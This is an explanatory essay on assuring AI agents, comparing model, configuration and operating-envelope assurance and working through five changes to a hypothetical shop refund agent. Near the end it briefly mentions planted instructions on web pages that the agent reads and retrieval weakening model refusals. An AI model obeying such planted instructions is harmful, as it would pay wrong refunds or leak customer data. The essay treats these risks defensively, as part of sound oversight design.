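An agent that takes a new path may make a call for which the shop has no recorded reply. The shop also has to update its saved pages and recordings from time to time, and the score may jump when it does. If it runs the same agent on the old and new sets on the same day, it can measure how much of the jump comes from the new material.

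## Whether an outside change should count as a change to the assured system

An approval of the shop's refund agent could cover the model alone, the exact configuration that the shop tested, or any configuration within a stated operating envelope. An outside change does not reopen an approval of the model alone, because the weights stay the same. It reopens an approval of the configuration only if it alters something the configuration includes, and an approval of the envelope only if it breaches a stated assumption. Approving an envelope works best for three of the five changes compared below, but only if the shop knows what the agent's safety depends on and somebody can check that those conditions still hold.

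### Assuring only the model

Many organizations assess models in isolation, but few people argue that this is enough. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, reported that most algorithmic assessments examined a system's general properties without specifying the conditions in which it would operate. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) comes closest to defending this practice in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and rejecting any blanket rule favoring either.

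The best argument for model assurance is that one set of tests can serve thousands of customers. The developer knows how it trained the model and can afford tests that an online shop could not, such as tests of whether the model can help someone build a weapon. The deployer knows its tools, documents and customers, so it seems sensible to leave those to the deployer. This division also makes liability fairly clear, since the developer answers for the model and the deployer for everything else. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in almost any setting, so it makes sense to test whether the model itself refuses to produce them.

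An approved model can still fail because of a fault outside it. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank in a trial where it made no live decisions. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule had dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese names. Under Vietnamese law, the bank, not the vendor, would have been liable for the missed matches. Approval of the model would not have covered the misconfigured rule.

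Model assurance also doesn't settle which changes reopen the shop's own approval, as deployer, of the refund agent. To decide that, the shop has to choose between assuring a configuration and assuring an envelope.

### Assuring the exact configuration

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the case for looking beyond the model in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety can't be answered without specifying the setting. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that leads the reader to a malicious page or attachment. The email can look like any urgent work message, and the model that writes it has no access to the page. To be sure of not helping with phishing, the model would have to refuse to write any emails.

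Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to other failures, such as prompt injection. They also do not propose a new approval after every change. Such a proposal would also need the premise that even a small change in the surroundings can make a safe system unsafe in ways that are hard to predict. The experiments described earlier partly support this premise. A single line in a prompt contributed to a decline in Claude Code, and one harness made some models more sycophantic and others less. But many other changes had little effect.

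*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes in detail how to assure configurations. Hsu formerly led the US agency that supervises national banks. The proposal is partly meant to fill a gap left by US bank regulators, who excluded AI agents from their new guidance on model risk in April 2026. It attaches each assurance claim to one *deployment*, which includes the model version, harness, tools, access credentials, hosting environment and responsible owner at a particular time. A claim about an agent that can only read data in a test environment therefore doesn't cover the same product with live credentials. Tuan and Sanyal similarly issue a certificate for one specific version of an agent.

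If an approval covers only the exact configuration that evaluators tested, nobody has to guess in advance which changes matter. But an agent that reads the live web could never keep such an approval if web pages count as part of the configuration. An edit to any page it might read would require another review, and more pages would change before anyone finished it. If web pages don't count, the approval leaves out something that can change the agent's answers.

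Tools cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Tool servers with more than one version in the public registry averaged almost two changes each in under a year. A company that uses ten such servers might face about 20 reviews a year, each requiring hundreds or thousands of test runs.

Reopening only part of the claim can save work. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a method that marks the parts of a safety argument that depend on live monitoring or on evidence not yet available. When the system changes or an alert persists, engineers start with those parts and decide whether each needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review. If the shop rebuilds its corpus, for example, it could retest whether the agent applies the returns policy correctly but not whether the agent reads delivery dates correctly.

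Deciding whether an outside change counts as a change to the assured system requires a map of which evidence depends on what. *ODD Change Management*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, advises engineers to model these dependencies before analyzing a change. For an AI agent, the map will have gaps. Anthropic found that a length limit added to its prompt did harm in combination with other prompt changes, which engineers could not have predicted from a list of separate components.

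Another answer is to limit what the agent can do, regardless of what it reads. Hsu and colleagues suggest this for company platforms on which staff build their own agents, such as Stripe's, which connects one agent service to more than 1,000 skills and tools. The platform's owner would get approval for limits on autonomy, actions and data access, and software would enforce them for every agent. A single counterexample would void the platform's claim that the limits hold, along with the claims of all the agents that rely on it. The shop could likewise have its payment account reject any refund above $100. That limit would hold whatever a web page contains, but the agent could still pay many wrong refunds of $90.

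Hsu and colleagues also reopen a claim only after some changes. Their scheme separates changes that void a claim, changes that need partial retesting and changes that have no effect. A new field of use, a more consequential type of action or the loss of an important control would normally void a claim. So would a change to the model or harness that can alter the tested behavior. But they list as an open research question which changes need a full evaluation and which need only a partial one. This is the hardest part of the problem, and they have not yet tried the scheme on real deployments.

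### Assuring an operating envelope

Envelope assurance makes a conditional claim. If *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the assumptions behind the evidence, the claim is:

$$(A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent is safe enough for its stated use}$$

For the refund agent, the assumptions might be that the refund service reads amounts in cents, that customers write in English, and that the corpus contains only current policies. A change that leaves all of these true does not require reassessing the claim. If one becomes false, the agent may still be safe, but the existing evidence is no longer enough to show that it is.

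#### Standards for automated driving

Makers of automated cars rely on envelopes because they cannot approve every road and every day's weather separately. In its standard ISO 21448, the international standards body ISO (2022) calls the envelope an *operational design domain* and defines it as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". The conditions can include place, time and surroundings, as well as the car's speed and sensors. When a highly automated car leaves its domain, the car itself must respond, for example by stopping safely.

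ISO 21448 also covers hazards that arise inside the domain when no part has failed. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for the vehicle ahead and brakes. There can therefore be good reason to reopen a claim even when no assumption has been breached. At Chevron's Richmond refinery, the pipe thinned dangerously although the oil never exceeded the unit's sulfur limit. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on what manufacturers should do once drivers are using the system, including monitoring incidents on the road.

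UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to keep checking their safety cases with *safety performance indicators*, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold casts doubt on a particular claim. *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020), a presentation on the standard, says the indicators should show whether the system behaves safely, whether the safety case's assumptions are true, and whether field data look as expected. The shop should therefore track wrong refunds as well as its list of assumptions.

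#### Dynamic safety cases

A *dynamic safety case* is a safety case that its owner keeps updating with data from the running system. Denney and colleagues first proposed the idea, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026). Cârlan and colleagues applied it to frontier AI in 2024 and demonstrated their method on a safety case about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Their method links safety claims to live measurements and partly automates the revision of the safety case, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

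Lee and colleagues propose a standard argument that a system is still acceptably safe after an update. In it, the company shows that it followed its change procedure, that safety results are not significantly worse than before, and that its indicators are within limits it set in advance. The comparison of safety results is convincing only if the test is large.

Some dynamic safety cases also use live data to update an estimated failure rate. In the simplest version, a company pools *k*₀ errors in *n*₀ tests with *k*₁ errors in *n*₁ live conversations:

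$$\text{estimated error rate} = \frac{k_0 + k_1}{n_0 + n_1}$$

Suppose the refund agent made 5 errors in 1,000 tests and then, after a change, 20 errors in 1,000 live conversations. Pooling the results gives an error rate of 25 / 2,000, or 1.25%. If the shop reopens its claim only when the pooled rate reaches 1.5%, it will do nothing, although the agent now makes errors in 2% of conversations. Pooling makes sense only while the old tests still represent the current system. After a breach, the shop should give the old tests much less weight or start a new estimate without them.

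#### Envelopes that are too wide or incomplete

A company can define the operating envelope so broadly that no change falls outside it. In ISO 21448, the domain of a fully automated car is "unlimited", so such a car could never leave it. Hsu and colleagues reject a single ordinary claim for a whole agent platform because it would be "too broad to bind anything".

The remedy is to demand evidence for the whole envelope, so that a wider envelope requires more testing. If the shop replaces "messages in English" with "messages in any language", it has to test many languages. But a company that assesses itself can skip those tests, which is a good reason for someone else to check the most consequential claims. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to evaluate its risks without first narrowing those uses, and recommends a separate risk assessment for each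 intended use.

Even a narrow envelope can leave out an important assumption. The Vietnamese bank could have listed accent marks only if it had thought of them. Systematic methods help but still leave gaps. When Tuan and Sanyal generated test scenarios from a structured description of each industry and its regulations, the scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements checked, compared with 33.1% for scenarios based on invented users.

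#### Assumptions that nobody can check

Some assumptions are easy to write down but very hard to monitor. The shop has no way to verify that every page its agent reads is accurate. Even simple conditions can be uncertain, because a car may not be able to detect whether conditions meet its safety case's definition of rain. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating how well safety-related AI components perform, notes that monitors typically report only whether a limit has been violated, not the probability of failure.

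If the shop cannot check an assumption, it can instead enforce a limit, such as a list of approved websites. It can also change the agent so that its safety no longer depends on the assumption, or give the approval an expiry date. Hsu and colleagues suggest that an approval could lapse after a fixed number of days unless somebody renews it with fresh information, and the claims in their examples last one month. An expiry date limits how long a false assumption can go unnoticed, but a month is far too long if refunds are a hundred times too large.

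An envelope may also describe where a system works but not how people run it. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, makes this criticism of operational design domains and recommends that companies also document workflows and staff roles. In the San Francisco power outage, Waymo's cars depended on remote assistants who could answer promptly. A domain that listed only roads, weather and traffic lights would have left out this dependence.

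#### Who sees the change and who holds the evidence

Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks who or what handles a departure from the operating environment in a safety case. With AI agents, the answer often involves two organizations. The payment company knows in advance that it will switch from cents to dollars but has never seen the shop's safety case, and the shop may not hear about the switch.

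The shop can narrow this gap by naming a person to check each assumption and asking suppliers to report changes that affect it. The payment company needs to know only that the shop relies on amounts in cents, so it does not have to read the whole safety case.

Hsu and colleagues show how this could work at a bank that uses an agent to sort out problem payments. A new version of the model is on the bank's list of changes that suspend the agent's approval. When the vendor releases one, the bank suspends the approval until it has retested the agent, and its governance committee sees the suspension the same day. The process depends on the vendor announcing the new version. If the vendor changed its servers without saying so, the bank would need its own tests to find out.

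### Five changes to the refund agent

Suppose the shop's agent has no web search at first, and staff approve any refund above $50. The table shows what each type of assurance requires after each of five changes.

| Change | Model assurance | Configuration assurance | Envelope assurance | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refund service switches from cents to dollars | Nothing | Review the agent, if the shop hears of the switch | Stop refunds, because an assumption is false | Payment company warns the shop; shop stops refunds |
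| The shop rebuilds its policy corpus | Nothing | Retest before using the new corpus | Check that the documents still meet the stated conditions | Shop |
| The shop switches on web search | Nothing | Review now and after every relevant page edit | Review now, and again if a stated limit fails | Shop |
| The model provider updates a serving library | Nothing, if the approval covers only the weights | Every customer retests | Review if results on fixed test prompts move outside a set range | Provider tests and gives notice; shop checks |
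| New customers arrive in a holiday surge | Nothing | Nothing, unless customers count as part of the configuration | Review if requests or staff workload leave the stated range | Shop |

#### The refund service's new unit

Envelope assurance works best for this change, provided the shop has listed the unit as an assumption. Configuration assurance also calls for a review, but the tool's name, version label and input format may look the same, so the shop's records would not show the change. Under model assurance, the shop is responsible but has nothing to check.

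The envelope has to describe the effect of a refund as well as the agent's actions. Tuan and Sanyal define an envelope by its permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties, regulatory rules and level of autonomy. Issuing a refund is a permitted action, and 2500 is still a valid number. A $2,500 payment would therefore comply unless a safety property limited how many dollars could leave the shop's account.

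The shop could send itself a small test refund every morning and compare the request with the money that arrives. Wrong refunds could still go out between tests, so the shop also needs the $100 limit on its payment account, set in dollars and separate from the number the agent sends. The payment company should announce the switch, and the shop should stop all refunds until it has corrected the agent.

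#### The rebuilt policy corpus

Configuration assurance is better here because the shop makes the change itself, knows when it happens and can test the new corpus before it affects any customer. An envelope might require every document to be current, but a rebuild could meet that condition and still separate a passage from the heading that limits it to business customers.

Live indicators could also miss the damage, since Ning and Li found that many answers can change while average accuracy barely moves. The shop should therefore compare old and new answers question by question. It does not need to reopen claims unrelated to its documents, such as who can access the payment account.

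#### Web search switched on

Switching on web search justifies a full review under either configuration or envelope assurance, because the agent gains a new tool and starts reading text that strangers wrote. Retrieval weakened refusals in the small models described earlier, and the shop cannot assume its own model is unaffected. If the approval covered only the model, this change would not trigger a review.

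Envelope assurance works better after the switch, because it does not require a new review every time somebody edits a page. The shop can approve a list of websites, keep its limit on refunds and deny the agent any tool that sends customer data to outsiders. It can also rely less on the web by having the agent use it for news of postal delays but take the returns policy only from the shop's own corpus. A false page about return periods should then matter much less. The shop still needs regular tests on the live web, since a page on an approved site can contain a planted instruction.

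#### The serving-library update

The model provider is best placed to handle this change. It knows when it will install the update, can run the old and new versions on the same prompts, and can share one result with all its customers. This favors model assurance, but only if the approval covers the serving stack as well as the weights. An approval of the weights alone would miss faults like those that made Claude's answers worse in 2025.

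Configuration assurance would make thousands of customers repeat much the same test, and many of them would never learn they needed to. But the provider cannot test every customer's prompts and tools. The provider should announce updates that could affect behavior, and the shop should run a small set of its own refund cases on a schedule. If the results fall outside the range it set in advance, the shop should pause the affected decisions and send the provider the failing cases.

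#### The holiday surge

Only envelope assurance clearly covers the surge, because no component of the agent has changed. The shop could state the range of daily requests, languages and types of return that its tests covered. In December, it might find that gifts make up 40% of returns, compared with 5% in the tests, and that many customers have no order number because somebody else bought the item. It could send gift returns to staff while it tests the agent on them.

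That response gives the staff more work, so the envelope should also limit their workload. Hsu and colleagues would count an agent as working under human approval only if people actually review its proposals. If the records show that they accept almost everything automatically, the agent is more autonomous than its settings indicate. The shop's staff might normally spend a minute on each refund above $50 and reject one in twenty. If they spend three seconds during the surge and reject none, the approval step no longer provides the review that the safety case depends on. The shop would then have to add staff, make customers wait longer or stop the agent from proposing larger refunds. It should choose before December, while the people who would have to review the agent still have time.
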